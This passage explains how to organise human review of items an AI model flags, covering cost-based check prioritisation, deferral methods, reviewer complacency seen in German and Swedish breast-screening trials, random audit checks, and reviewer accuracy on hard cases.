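Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a payment, the reviewer has a 5 percent chance, and a mistake costs 20 euros. Checking the payment is worth 5 euros. For another item, the chances are 60 and 10 percent and a mistake costs 4 euros, so checking it is worth only 2 euros. The reviewer should check the payment first, even though the model is more confident about it.

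The builder also has to decide in advance what happens to flagged items that nobody has time to check. A stronger model could handle some of them, and others could wait or go out with a clear warning. Releasing them as if someone had checked them would leave any errors unmarked. Researchers have begun to build workload limits into training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method, *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, that controls how cases are distributed among decision-makers.

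### Reviewers who relax when there is no flag

Flags can make people less careful with the items that aren't flagged. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Part of this difference is reasonable, because an image with nothing suspicious in it takes less time to read.

The published counts are not enough to tell whether the radiologists also became less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where the radiologists did not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. Less careful reading could explain the difference, but so could chance or how the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

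A builder can get clearer evidence by hiding the tags on a random share of items and comparing how many errors reviewers find with and without tags. If reviewers chose when to use the AI, they might use it for easier cases, which could skew the comparison.

The mix of items in the queue can also affect reviewers' judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their standards when AI triage gives them an unusually high share of cancers. The Swedish researchers tried to use this effect by telling radiologists the risk scores, hoping to make them more alert with high-risk images and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones.

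If reviewers normally see only flagged items, the builder can add random unflagged ones to the queue without telling reviewers which they are. The nine reviewers in the earlier example can check 648 items a day, which leaves room for 48 random checks. If 1 percent of the 9,400 unflagged items are wrong, there are 94 errors a day, and reviewers will find about one every two days through these checks. The checks are therefore mainly useful for auditing the flags over time.

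### Items that are hard for the reviewer too

Reviewers' overall accuracy can be as misleading as a strong model's. Suppose reviewers get 95 percent of ordinary items right but only 60 percent of flagged ones. A builder who relied on the first figure would expect 30 mistakes among the 600 flagged items reviewed each day, but the reviewers would make 240.

A sample of flagged items whose correct answers later become known can reveal the problem. The model can then keep the kinds of items it handles better than the reviewers do, as in the melanoma example. For the rest, reviewers may need information that the model didn't have. A doctor can order more tests, and a clerk can call the supplier about a smudged invoice.

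Reviewers also need a way to pass on items they can't resolve. In the Swedish trial, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two colleagues reassessed it together. They did so for 3.8 percent of the women in the AI group and 3.7 percent in the standard group, so reading most examinations alone did not noticeably increase referrals.
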